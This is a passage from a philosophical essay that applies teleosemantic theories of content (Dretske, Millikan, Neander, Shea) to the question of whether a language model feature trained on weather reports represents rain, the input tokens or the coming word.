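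Dretske discussed these bacteria in 1986 because the upward swim looked like a natural mistake that did not depend on anybody's interpretation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he then found that his theory did not determine whether the swim was a mistake. The magnets might have the function of indicating the local magnetic field, geomagnetic north or oxygen-free water, and the bacterium has made a mistake only if they have certain of these functions.

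| Situation | "The local field points this way" | "Geomagnetic north is this way" | "There is less oxygen this way" | Does the bacterium live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It swims in its home waters | True | True | True | Yes |
| A bar magnet draws it up to the surface | True | False | False | No |
| Someone moves it to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes up towards the north | True | True | False | No |
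| A bar magnet happens to draw it south into oxygen-free water | True | False | True | Yes |

Selection could not settle the matter for Dretske, because the magnets indicate the water by indicating the field.

The bacterium is in one way a harder case for Neander than the toad. A worm causes the image on the toad's retina, but a lack of oxygen does not cause the bacterium's magnet to turn. The magnet points towards oxygen-free water only because the magnetic field happens to slope towards the sea floor. The bacterium therefore cannot have the function, in Neander's sense, of responding to oxygen-free water. On a theory built on response functions, its signal can represent only a magnetic cause.

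### From the consumer's success to the content

Millikan thinks of every representation as a message from a producer to one or more consumers. Selection or learning has adapted the producer and consumers to work together, and they may be parts of one animal or separate animals. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby, which are the consumers, dive for cover. For a feature in a language model, the obvious consumer is the output layer.

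To find out what a signal represents, we can follow these steps:

1. Identify the consumer's selected-effects function.
2. Look at the past occasions on which consumers performed that function and so helped to preserve their kind.
3. Ask which correspondence between the signals and the world helps to explain those successes.

Diving helped the beavers' ancestors when there was danger and wasted their energy when there was none, so a tail slap means danger. Millikan calls the conditions that explain past success "Normal". A Normal condition differs from a normal cause in Schulte's sense because it need not have triggered the signal. Millikan also requires only that the signal matched the condition often enough for consumers to benefit, whereas Dretske's strict notion of indication required a probability of one.

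She also requires the correspondence to be systematic. A slap at a certain time and place corresponds to danger at that time and place. The honeybee's waggle dance follows a richer rule. The length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the watching bees fly accordingly. Because the correspondence follows a rule, even a dance that no bee has performed before can have content.

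In the bacterium, the consumer is whatever drives the cell forward, and its function is to bring the cell into water where it can live. Swimming the way the magnets pointed did this in the past because there was less oxygen in that direction. The alignment of the magnets therefore means "oxygen-free water this way". This is the only description in the table that is true in exactly the rows where the bacterium survives. Millikan would add that the alignment is also an instruction to go that way. She calls signals that both describe and instruct "pushmi-pullyu representations".

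A bacterium may not contain a consumer, because the magnets turn the whole cell and no separate part reads them. Ryder and colleagues describe Peter Godfrey-Smith's similar worry that rats' internal maps may have no reader distinct from the map. Millikan accepts this and says that producers and consumers "can overlap in their components".

Michael Rescorla raises a more basic objection. He argues that explaining the behaviour of bees and bacteria, unlike explaining human psychology, does not require attributing truth conditions to them. Millikan replies that he demands the explanatory role truth conditions have in psychology without saying what that role is. On her account, they explain how an individual's behaviour is coordinated with its surroundings. Rescorla's objection seems strong for any single journey of a bacterium, which we can explain completely by the magnets, the field and the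 oxygen. Content adds a reason to classify the fatal upward swim as an error, but Rescorla could say that biologists do not need that classification.

### Why the retinal image drops out

Frogs hunt much as toads do. A small, dark, moving object produces a signal in the frog's visual system, and the prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. The prey-catching system's function is to provide food. It did so in the past when the signal coincided with something the frog could eat, so the signal means "frog food here now". It does not mean "fly", because any other nourishing insect would have served as well.

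Neither the light reflected from a fly nor the image on the retina has ever nourished a frog. We can express this in the same way as Roche and Sober's point about dogs and retinal patterns. Suppose the frog has snapped and there is food within reach of its tongue. Whether an image came before the snap then makes no difference to its chance of a meal:

Pr(meal | snap, food in reach, image) = Pr(meal | snap, food in reach)

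A nearer link in the causal chain makes the more distant ones irrelevant to how the brain state is produced. Once the retinal pattern was there, it made no difference to the brain state whether a dog had produced it. The success of the resulting behaviour, however, depends on the more distant link, and given that link, the nearer one makes no difference. A theory based on success therefore reaches the distal object without needing a rule about means and ends or constancy mechanisms.

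This also helps with Balthazar's two surfaces. If perceivers gained something by treating white surfaces as white, they presumably gained it from the surfaces, not from a region of the incoming light being the brightest. Schulte's difficulty was that both properties were present on every successful occasion, but Millikan can ask which of them contributed to the success.

The same reasoning applies when an object has many signs. Ryder and colleagues report Millikan's example of a baby who recognises her mother by smell and voice. The only purpose of responding to the smell and voice is to make the baby respond appropriately to her mother, so the baby's concept is of her mother.

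### Lead pellets and black dots

Frogs also snap at lead pellets. Critics of teleosemantics have argued that selection could not have given the frog's signal the content "food" rather than "food or pellet", because in a world without pellets, a signal with either content would have made frogs snap on the same occasions.

In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen shows that the "or" is a distraction. Pellets did not exist when frogs evolved, but frogs surely snapped at other useless things. Let F be the things that trigger the signal and nourish the frog, and G the things that trigger it but do not nourish the frog. "F or G" then covers exactly the things that trigger the signal. The choice is therefore between the nourishing triggers and all the triggers, and selection can distinguish these because only the nourishing ones helped frogs survive. Allen does not think this decides the content, which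 in his view depends on how well the sciences do with one theory or another. He adds that scientists do not disagree about how to translate frogs' signals.

Fodor offers a more careful version of the objection, which Millikan discussed in 2021. Where frogs hunt, a small black particle moving in a certain way is probably a fly. If the signal means only "black particle here", its truth still makes a meal likely and so seems to explain the frog's success just as well.

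Millikan replied that this explanation is statistical and that the theory needs a causal explanation of success. Each time a frog ate, the benefit came from something nourishing on its tongue. The particle's blackness was only evidence that it would be nourishing. Fodor's supporters also say that a frog's tongue mechanism is not malfunctioning when it brings in a pellet. Millikan answers that they confuse malfunction with failure caused by outside conditions. On her view, a healthy frog can make a mistake, but on Neander's theory a frog with a normal visual system makes none when it snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet.

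The argument works against the claim that blackness explains the nourishment. But blackness did help cause each meal, because it helped trigger the signal, without which the frog would not have snapped. Millikan has to leave out this step and begin with the signal already in place. That is reasonable if the consumer's success determines content, but Neander rejects that assumption, and her theory was never meant to explain meals by the truth of the signal.

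Philosophers are still writing about the frog. Millikan's *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* appeared in *Mind & Language* in 2024, and Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) proposes what he calls a "causal-behavioral teleosemantics".

### Truth by accident

In her exchange with Neander in *Millikan and Her Critics*, Millikan used the lucky belief about Dan Dennett to support her view that a representation's function is to have certain effects, while its origin determines whether it carries information. The last row of the bacterium's table is a similar case, because the bar magnet carries no information about oxygen but the bacterium still survives.

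This shows that a representation can be true without carrying information, but not that producer-based theories give the wrong contents, because Neander can agree that the belief is true. On her theory, a state with the content "there's C" is true when C is there, whatever caused the state on that occasion. Only the state's function has to involve causation by C.

Millikan's stronger argument is that we can represent things that never cause our representations. Tomorrow, for example, does not cause our thoughts about it. Similarly, the direction of the North Star carries information about the direction of the North Pole, although the pole does not move the star. In such cases the sign and the thing it stands for may have a common cause, or some other connection that lasts long enough to be useful. Neander restricts her theory to sensory and perceptual states, so thoughts about tomorrow are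 not counterexamples to it, but she still needs a different theory for much of the mind. The bacterium is harder for her to set aside, because if its magnets represent anything, and what they represent is a lack of oxygen, then even a very simple sensory state can represent something that does not cause it.

### Everything else a meal depends on

Oxygen, roughly normal gravity and a working tongue all help to explain how a frog's ancestors caught food, so it is not obvious why the frog's signal means only that there is food.

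Millikan's requirement of a systematic correspondence gives one answer, which Ryder and colleagues illustrate with beavers. Beavers need oxygen to flee, but the time and place of a tail slap vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything about oxygen. According to the encyclopedia, Shea (2005) and Bergman (2021) give a related answer. A condition counts only if it is specific to the signal, meaning that the consumer does not need it when the signal is absent and it does not normally hold then. A frog has oxygen and a working tongue whether or not the signal occurs, so neither counts.

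A bird's alarm call is a problem for this second answer. Allen describes chickens that give an alarm call about a hawk only when other birds are nearby to benefit. Without an audience the call would help nobody, so the audience is a condition of its success and is closely tied to the call. Yet ethologists translate the call as "avian predator present", not "avian predator and companion present". Millikan could say that the call has no consumer unless an audience is there. The hawk, not the bird's own presence, explains why a bird that hears the call escapes.

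Other conditions can fail even when the food is there. The fly may carry an infection, or a crow may be standing close by. Neander (1995) argued that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal must mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on without an obvious end. According to Bergman (2021), a theory can fail here by assigning implausible contents or by assigning no unique content. Neander's objection is of the first kind, since the long condition may be quite determinate, but it is implausible that a frog represents it.

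Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that matched the whole condition. It could have that function only if it were sensitive to something in the light that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing in the light does. Her reply limits the content by what the producer can detect, which surprises readers who took her theory to depend on the consumer alone, a reading she rejects.

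How much this reply achieves depends on what it is to carry information. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is food within reach 2 per cent of the time, but 50 per cent of the time when the signal occurs. Suppose also that nine flies in ten are free of infection, whether or not a frog has seen them. Then:

- Pr(uninfected food) = 0.018
- Pr(uninfected food | signal) = 0.45

In the merely probabilistic sense, the signal carries plenty of information about uninfected food. Millikan would need a stricter test that considers "uninfected" and "food" separately. The signal does not distinguish infected flies from healthy ones, so the test would remove "uninfected" and leave "food". But the signal does not distinguish edible black particles from inedible ones either, so Neander can ask why this insensitivity is enough to remove "uninfected" but not "food". The answer has to be that such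 particles were usually food where frogs lived, so the signal carried information about food even though the frog could not tell food from an imitation.

### Is food something a frog can see?

Even "frog food" may be too rich a content for a visual signal. Paul Pietroski illustrated this objection in 1992 with an imaginary species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state B that red things cause. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Selection preserves the mutation only because it helps the mutants escape predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at that hour.

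On Millikan's theory, B means roughly that there are no snorf in that direction, and nothing in the kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible. The kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would join them.

The flag example supports Pietroski less than he hopes, because Millikan would predict the same behaviour and describe it as a fatal error, as with the frog and the pellet. She accepts that B represents that there are fewer snorf this way, and asks how a tortoise could think that there is food in a certain direction if only visible properties could be contents, since nutritional value is invisible. She also thinks the example is persuasive partly because it mistakenly attributes to the whole animal a content that belongs to a state of one of its parts. Price sides with Millikan, arguing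 that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red.

In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) proposes an empirical test to replace the appeal to intuition. Like Neander, he objects that Millikan's theory leaves out the surface features that vision science starts from.

This is a real drawback in the case of the frog, but it may be a smaller one for animals whose visual states have many uses. Someone who sees that a ball is round may catch it, roll it, draw it or look for a box that it fits. The ball need not be edible, valuable or dangerous. As far as the visual state is concerned, all these uses succeed because the ball is round. The consumers then all depend on the same surface property, and Millikan's theory can give that property as the content. The kimu are a hard case because Pietroski gave their red-detector only one use that mattered.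 If they also used it to find ripe fruit, "no snorf this way" would no longer explain all of its successes.

### Shea's input condition

Suppose a mutant frog has no working eyes, and a timer in its brain makes it snap straight ahead once a minute. Now and then it catches a fly. If flies are plentiful, this might be enough for selection to preserve the timer. The snaps that succeed do so because there is food in front of the frog, so a theory on which content depends only on the consumer of the signal seems to imply that each pulse of the timer means "food here now". It is more natural to say that the frog is guessing and that the pulses represent nothing.

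Shea (2007), in *Consumers Need Information*, proposed a condition that excludes such cases. His starting point was that scientists often explain why an animal's behaviour succeeded by saying that a true representation caused it. Shea argued that teleosemantics could not justify this practice for simple organisms. If a signal's truth condition is defined as whatever explains the success of its use, then saying that the frog ate because its signal was true comes close to saying that it succeeded because the condition for its success was met.

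He therefore added an input condition, that a simple representation must carry correlational information about what it represents. Roughly, the signal R must make the condition C more likely:

Pr(C | R) > Pr(C)

The timer fails because food is no more likely during a pulse than at any other time. The ordinary frog and the bacteria in their home waters pass.

Millikan replied the same year that we can explain successful behaviour by the truth of the representation behind it without mentioning information. That seems right for any one meal. "There was food where the frog snapped" is a good explanation, and using past successes to work out that the signal is about food doesn't make it empty. But it doesn't explain why the frog keeps snapping in the right places. To explain that, we have to mention the connection between flies and signals, and Millikan agrees that a simple representational system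 must depend on something of the sort. She prefers what she calls "locally recurrent natural information", a connection that need only hold where the animal lives. The bacterium shows why location matters, because its compass leads it to oxygen-free water in one hemisphere and the wrong way in the other.

The two therefore disagree mainly about whether information belongs in the explanation of success, and less about whether detectors need it. Shea's condition also leaves most of the other problems unsolved. It rules out the oxygen that a frog breathes, which is there with or without the signal. It does not rule out "uninfected food", as the figures above show, or "no snorf this way", because the hilltops where kimu see red at dawn really are safer than the valley. A retinal image meets the condition more easily than a fly does, since it is more closely correlated with the signal, so the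 consumer is still needed to explain why the signal represents the fly rather than the image.

Shea's later theory, "varitel semantics" (2018), is stricter. It requires a system to produce its outcome robustly, which includes producing it in response to a range of inputs. According to the encyclopedia, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement. A bacterium that steers by its magnets alone would presumably not meet it either, and its compass would then represent neither the magnetic field nor the oxygen.

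## A feature trained on weather reports: what gradient descent selects for

A toad's prey detector has its function because it helped the toad's ancestors eat. A language model's rain feature instead forms within weeks or months, in a single network with no ancestors or offspring. If training cannot give the feature a function, informational teleosemantics implies that it represents nothing, so we need not ask whether it represents the rain, the report or the tokens.

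### Selection without a population

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Developers begin with random weights, run the network on some text and calculate a loss, which measures how bad its predictions were. They then use gradient descent to calculate, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and move the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pre-training consists of many such updates.

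Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, summarise the procedure as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have improved the score. The check usually uses calculus rather than trial and error, and the altered networks never run. Nothing varies at random from one update to the next, and the network doesn't compete with other networks.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is close enough to natural selection for teleosemantics. Training tends to retain weights that reduce prediction error, as natural selection tends to retain traits that improve fitness. The crucial difference, in their view, is that training lacks random variation, but they consider this irrelevant because both processes optimise something and so provide a standard of normal and abnormal performance. They seem right about randomness, since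 a selected-effects function depends on why a trait persisted, and a useful gene would have persisted for the same reason if its mutation had been directed. Training also lacks a population, and this difference is harder to dismiss because selection normally requires some things to do better than others.

Garson developed his broader theory of functions partly to explain how a brain can acquire new functions within a lifetime. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. A connection between nerve cells can gain a function by outlasting other connections. An infant's piercing cry can also gain one if the infant keeps using it because it brings the father.

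The phrase "in a population" is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks erode and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting the waves. Garson first replied that these rocks are not a population because they do not affect one another's survival. His critics then described rocks that do. Neander imagined a pile in which the waves rub the rocks together, Schulte a rockfall, and Brandon Conley a rock tumbler. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource in a way that helps or hinders the others' use of it. Rocks in a tumbler do not meet this requirement, because they wear each other down without using anything.

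Garson's examples come from brains and behaviour, but the features of a network arguably meet this condition too. Suppose a model has two words to choose from and adds up the contributions of its features to get a score for "rain". Let p be the probability it gives to "rain", and let y be 1 if "rain" comes next and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is proportional to

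p − y

Every feature that contributes to the score receives an update proportional to this number and to its own activity. Once one feature has brought p close to y, little error remains to strengthen another feature that would do the same job. The limited error therefore creates the competition that seemed to be missing, somewhat as a limited food supply does among organisms. The comparison is imperfect because an update reshapes features as well as strengthening or weakening them.

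Someone who thinks that functions require copying could instead appeal to Millikan's theory, on which a new item can have a derived function if something with a function of its own produced it as a means of performing that function. Conley uses this idea to give functions to synapses, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends its importance for traits that no selection process has favoured. A network's derived functions would presumably come from the people who built it. A talk at Umeå University on Word2Vec, an early program for turning words into lists of numbers, discussed how far intentions determine an artefact's function. But if the developers' thoughts supply the feature's meaning, the meaning is borrowed, and Papineau's regress begins again.

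On Shea's theory, an output can have a function if feedback from earlier outputs of the same kind helped to dispose the system to produce it, which requires neither copying nor a population. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend this approach for artificial systems. They point out that on Shea's view even a creature assembled by accident, with no evolutionary past, could acquire representations once learning had stabilised its successes. Gradient descent fits Shea's condition well, because updates based on earlier predictions led the network to give high probabilities to the right words.

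Training can therefore confer functions according to both Garson's theory and Shea's, though both were designed for other cases. However, the feedback was about word predictions, so it is a further claim that any feature has the function of responding to rain.

### A loss that depends only on text

For a single prediction, the loss is

L = −log₂ Pr(actual next token | earlier tokens)

where the probability is the one the model assigned. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, the loss is 0 bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one quarter costs 2. The update is then

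new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of L

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the old weights, the text and settings that the developers chose. Whether it rained appears nowhere. If a novelist had written the same words about an imaginary storm, or a machine typing at random had produced them by luck, the update would have been the same:

Pr(update | old weights, text, rain) = Pr(update | old weights, text, no rain)

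No such equation holds for the toad. If a toad snaps in response to a worm-shaped image, its chance of a meal depends on whether there is a worm:

Pr(meal | snap, image, worm) > Pr(meal | snap, image, no worm)

The worm affects the toad's fitness by being seen and also by being eaten, and the effect of being eaten does not pass through the retina. Rain can affect a model's weights through the words already on the page and through the next word, but both are text. The view that such models represent only patterns among words starts from this difference.

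The same gap has practical consequences in an example from Cappelen and Dever. A bank's imaginary program, SmartCredit, gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550 and refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes that number mean anything about her creditworthiness. The bank explains that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, each containing a person's history and the score a human credit assessor had given them. The bank wanted to know about creditworthiness, but training reduced the difference between SmartCredit's scores and the assessors' scores. Whether these people repaid their loans affected training only by influencing the assessors. If the assessors had been unfairly hard on some group, a network that copied their unfairness would have had a lower error than one that judged the group correctly.

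The toad example seems to support the same conclusion about rain. The toad's detector does not have the function of responding to the rain that brings up worms, because a worm was food whatever had brought it up. Similarly, correctly predicting the word "rain" reduces a model's loss, whatever made somebody write the word. One might say there was selection *of* responding to rain but selection *for* predicting the word.

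### Rain as a common cause

The comparison with the toad leaves out how a model predicts the word. A toad can see the worm, so it does not need to know about the rain that brought the worm up. A model computes its activations before the next token is available, so it can use the earlier words to predict that token only if they are connected to it. In a weather report they often are, because the same rain caused both.

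Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that language models merely learn to predict words. They argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text, as some grasp of physics would help with predicting a physics textbook. Training on next-token prediction could then select for tracking features of the external world. They respond to the further objection that cats do not cause a model's activations by arguing that cats cause text about cats, and the text causes the activations. They also appeal to the philosopher Dennis Stampe, who used the barometer as an example of a representation whose object does not cause it.

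In the weather report, rain causes both the earlier words and the next word, just as falling air pressure causes both the needle's movement and the storm. A better animal comparison than the toad would be a bird that flies to a lawn whenever it feels rain on its feathers. Rain, not the worms, sets off the bird's detector, and rain also explains why going to the lawn benefits the bird, because it brings up worms. On Neander's theory, the detector therefore has the function of responding to rain.

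Her theory gives a similar result for the model. The next word is not a candidate, because it does not cause the activation that predicts it. Rain and the earlier tokens can both cause the activation, and responding to either can help explain why training favoured the feature. Under Neander's rule, rain would take priority, since responding to the tokens was useful because they were signs of rain. An opponent can rightly say that the tokens were also useful because they were signs of the next word, but in the simplest cases they were signs of the next word only because they were signs of rain.

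Other cases are less simple. The person who writes the next word has usually written the earlier ones too. Once we know what that person believes about the weather and intends to write, the weather itself may tell us nothing more about the next word:

Pr(next word | earlier words, writer's state of mind, rain) = Pr(next word | earlier words, writer's state of mind)

The writer's state of mind is then the nearest common cause. A novelist's plan for a storm connects the words of a chapter just as effectively as a real storm connects the words of a report. The argument therefore favours rain over the writer's thoughts only where rain affects the text by separate routes, such as an instrument and an eyewitness, or two independent witnesses.

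Experiments show that networks can learn to track hidden common causes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states, each of which produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. Although the network received only the symbols, its activations came to encode the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, arranged in the predicted geometrical pattern. The activations also carried information about symbols beyond the next one.

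This supports the claim that predicting symbols can lead a network to track what produces them. But an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states also determine its forecasts for all later symbols, so the same activations can be described as a forecast of the whole continuation, with no mention of hidden states. Any feature that is useful for prediction can be redescribed this way.

### The reporter and the stand-in

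In an invented town, it rains on half the days. Each day the newspaper prints a reporter's name, the reading of an automatic rain gauge, and a one-word report, either "rain" or "dry". The gauge never fails. The regular reporter looks out of the window and always gets the weather right. On one day in ten, whatever the weather, a stand-in takes over and writes "dry" without looking. The report is therefore wrong on one rainy day in ten, always under the stand-in's name. A model reads the name and the gauge reading, then predicts the report.

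If the model tracks the rain alone, it has no loss on dry days, when the report always says "dry". On rainy days it does best to give "rain" a probability of 0.9 and "dry" a probability of 0.1. Its average loss on those days is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Half the days are rainy, so the average over all days is about 0.23 bits. The other figures follow in the same way.

| What the model's features track | Average loss per day, in bits |
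|---|---|
| Neither the rain nor the reporter | 0.99 |
| The reporter | 0.90 |
| The rain | 0.23 |
| The coming report | 0 |
| The rain and the reporter, with a feature for each | 0 |

Most of the possible improvement comes from tracking the rain. A feature that did so would cut the loss from 0.99 to 0.23 bits, and training would strengthen it for that reason. If gradient descent is a selection process at all, this is a good example of selection for a feature that tracks the rain.

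The last 0.23 bits are different because, on a rainy day when the stand-in is working, a model that tracks only the rain gives "dry" a probability of 0.1 and incurs a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The feature tracked the weather correctly, but this increased the loss, so the update reduces the feature's influence on the prediction. A toad that correctly detects a worm may still fail to catch it, but detecting worms correctly did not make its ancestors do worse.

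A network can remove the remaining loss in two ways. It might have one feature that becomes active only when the gauge is wet and the regular reporter's name is at the top, and so matches the coming report exactly. Or it might have a feature for rain and another for the stand-in, with the second cancelling the effect of the first. Both networks give the same probabilities for every possible newspaper, so their losses are equal and provide no basis for selecting one over the other.

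On a theory of response functions, even the single feature does not represent the coming report, because the report comes too late to cause it. Its content would be closer to "it is raining and the regular reporter is on duty". Collier requires only covariation, so on that view the report can be a candidate. The example therefore does not show by itself whether rain-tracking remains a separate function or is only part of a more complicated one.

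Varied text might break the tie. Suppose the newspaper also says whether that evening's football match took place, and rain always stops the match. The single feature for the coming report is inactive on 55 per cent of days, and it rained on one in eleven of those. A model with only this feature would have an average loss of about 0.24 bits a day when predicting whether the match took place, whereas a model with a rain feature would have no loss on that prediction. The network with separate features for rain and reporter can predict both the weather word and the match word perfectly.

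In a Caltech thesis, Vafeidis proves that any system competent at enough related tasks must implicitly represent the variables underlying those tasks, in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can recover. Predicting many different words about wet days is plausibly a set of such tasks. The proof concerns what a competent system's activations must contain, so it gives a reason to expect a recoverable rain variable but doesn't show that training selected any particular feature *for* tracking rain. A network could also hold one feature for the report and another for the match. Reusing a rain feature looks more economical, especially if a hundred other words depend on the weather, but economy can explain the reuse only if it affects training.

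### What training histories could show

The two loss-free networks could have different training histories. Developers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and researchers can test how the features in each copy respond. For the invented newspaper, the input that would reveal a difference is a wet gauge reading under the stand-in's name.

Suppose a feature for wet readings appears early, while the average loss falls to around 0.23 bits. If the feature still responds to wet readings under the stand-in's name after the loss has fallen to zero, and a second feature has developed that cancels its effect, then the network has kept a feature that tracks rain and corrected for the reporter. If the original feature has stopped responding to wet readings under that name, training has turned it into one that tracks the conditions for the report. Removing the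 feature at successive checkpoints would also show which predictions it was improving at each stage, which might explain why training kept it.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did a study of this general kind, though not on weather, in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They examined seven checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At four layers of each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They matched features across checkpoints by comparing the inputs that activated them.

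Features appeared and disappeared rapidly in the first 1 per cent of training, after which new ones formed at about a fortieth of the earlier rate. Roughly fifty features in each model persisted through most of the checkpoints. By the end of that first stage, 73 per cent of the smaller model's persistent features and 59 per cent of the larger model's were already present. The smaller model was still predicting badly at that point, with a loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the persistent features were weakly active even in the random starting weights.

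These findings make gradient descent look more like selection than its equations do. The random starting weights produce some chance variation among features, and training keeps some features while others disappear. Among the smaller model's features at the end of the first stage, 43 per cent of those with the most widely spread activity survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of those with the least. But persistence alone does not give a feature a function, since hard rocks also persist and have no function. Part of the difference may come from the method, because researchers have fewer examples by which to recognise a rarely active feature later.

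The evidence that the persistent features were useful comes from removing them. When Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from the smaller model, its loss rose by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 nats when they removed a similar number of features that were equally broad in scope but less persistent. The uncertainty ranges overlap. In the larger model the difference was clearer, with increases of 0.52 and 0.14 nats. Features that persist and lower the loss are at least candidates for having been kept because they lower it, but a removal test shows what a feature does at one checkpoint, not why it survived until then.

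The inputs that activated a persistent feature settled early, but the feature's effect on the model's predictions kept changing for the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues use "function" to mean what activates a feature, which differs from the selected-effects sense. When they reset the effects of the persistent features in the finished models to what they had been at the end of the first stage, the loss rose about as much as if they had removed the features.

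If a rain feature developed in this way, it would support the version with two features. Its response to wet readings would stay the same, and training would handle the stand-in by adjusting later processing. But this extrapolates from a pattern found in about fifty very broad features in small models. The features whose removal did the most damage concerned the boundaries between bytes, the units in which computers store text, and it is implausible that such features have the function of tracking anything beyond the text.

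There is also evidence that some features anticipate words. Goldstein and Levinstein report 2025 research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, gets from input to output. When the model composed poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word. So a feature active on rainy pages could realistically match a coming report of rain, and researchers would have to test for this rather than assume that the feature tracks rain.

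An older experiment suggests how training might favour one of two solutions that have the same loss on the training examples. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. Much later, it acquired a general method that worked on new sums, and the memorised answers dropped out. Training also penalised large weights, which pushed the network to keep changing after it had learned its examples. A similar penalty might favour one rain feature with many uses over a separate feature for every word. In that case, the penalty would be part of the explanation for the rain feature, along with the loss.

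Finding activations that correlate with the weather would be much weaker evidence, since correlation alone can't show which link in the causal chain a feature has the function of detecting. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations between activations and any given property become more numerous as models grow. A researcher who searches a large model for an activation that increases when it rains is therefore likely to find one, whether or not training selected for it.

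Even a complete record of training could not establish that a feature has the function of responding to rain. If a machine had typed the newspaper at random and happened to produce the same text, every update would have been the same, and the features would have formed, persisted and disappeared at the same steps. Yet rain would not explain why wet readings go with the word "rain", so no feature could have the function of responding to it. Researchers who want to credit a feature with that function therefore need evidence about the newspaper as well as the network. They need to show that the gauge stood outdoors and worked, and that the regular reporter did look out of the window.

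## The same feature read by the output layer: what counts as success

For a simple newspaper, Neander's theory favours rain as the content of the rain feature, because rain helps to cause the feature's activity. On Millikan's theory, the content depends instead on what the mechanism using the signal needs to succeed. This made food the content of the frog's signal, so we might expect it to make the weather the content of the rain feature.

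A language model has several candidate consumers, some of them outside the network.

| Candidate consumer | What it is for | What must hold for it to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers | Calculating intermediate results that improve the prediction | This depends on the calculation |
| The output layer | Giving a high probability to the token that comes next | The next token is one that the feature made more probable |
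| The whole deployed system | Whatever people built it or use it for, such as answering questions about the weather | For a question about rain, the answer is true |
| A human reader | Learning about the weather from the answer | The sentence is true |

### What the output layer needs

For each token, the output layer has a weight that determines how much the rain feature's activity adds to that token's score. If the weight for "umbrella" is large and positive, the feature's activity makes that word more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss. The output layer's role is to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

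Consider four passages that all activate the feature. The output layer succeeds if the feature's activity lowers the loss.

| Passage | "It rained" | "A wet-weather word comes next" | Does the output layer succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a real storm, continuing with "umbrella" | True | True | Yes |
| A novel about an imaginary storm, continuing with "umbrella" | False | True | Yes |
| A report of a real storm, continuing with "football" | True | False | No |
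| A novel about an imaginary storm, continuing with "marriage" | False | False | No |

The description about words is true in exactly the rows where the output layer succeeds, just as "there is less oxygen this way" was true whenever the bacterium survived. The description about the weather is not. Once the layer has made its prediction, the loss depends only on the next token:

Pr(low loss | prediction, next token, rain) = Pr(low loss | prediction, next token)

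On Millikan's theory, then, the feature means roughly that a wet-weather word is coming. Neander's theory excludes the next token because that token does not cause the feature's activity, but Millikan does not require a signal's content to be one of its causes. So the two theories can agree that the feature is not about the tokens that activated it, but disagree about whether it is about the rain that led to those tokens or the word that follows them.

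Other applications of teleosemantics also assign contents that are about text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that represents words as lists of numbers. He concludes that these lists both describe and instruct, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* likewise concludes that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words appear together.

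It is less clear whether the rain feature is about the next word itself or about how often such words occur. Suppose its activity raises the probability of "umbrella" from 1 to 20 per cent and reduces the probabilities of all other words in proportion. If "umbrella" comes next, the loss falls by log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If another word comes next, the loss rises by log₂(0.99/0.80), or about 0.3 bits. The feature therefore lowers the average loss if "umbrella" follows more than about one time in fifteen.

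If the content is "'umbrella' comes next", the feature could be wrong most of the time and still be useful, like the jumpy vervets' eagle call. If the content is instead "'umbrella' is fairly common in passages like this", the feature would usually be right. Both descriptions are about text, but the second seems more suitable for a layer that produces probabilities, because giving a word a 20 per cent chance isn't a mistake just because the word doesn't appear.

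### Does the layer succeed because of the weather?

Someone might reply that the output layer succeeds because of the weather, just as the frog succeeds because of food. If it had not rained, the reporter would not have written about umbrellas. The rain explains why the later words of the report fit the earlier ones, and so why the layer predicted them correctly.

This is true of many reports. But rain also brings up the worms a toad eats, and so far we have no more reason to say that the feature represents rain than to say that the toad's prey detector does. Predicting the word "umbrella" reduces the loss whatever made the reporter write it.

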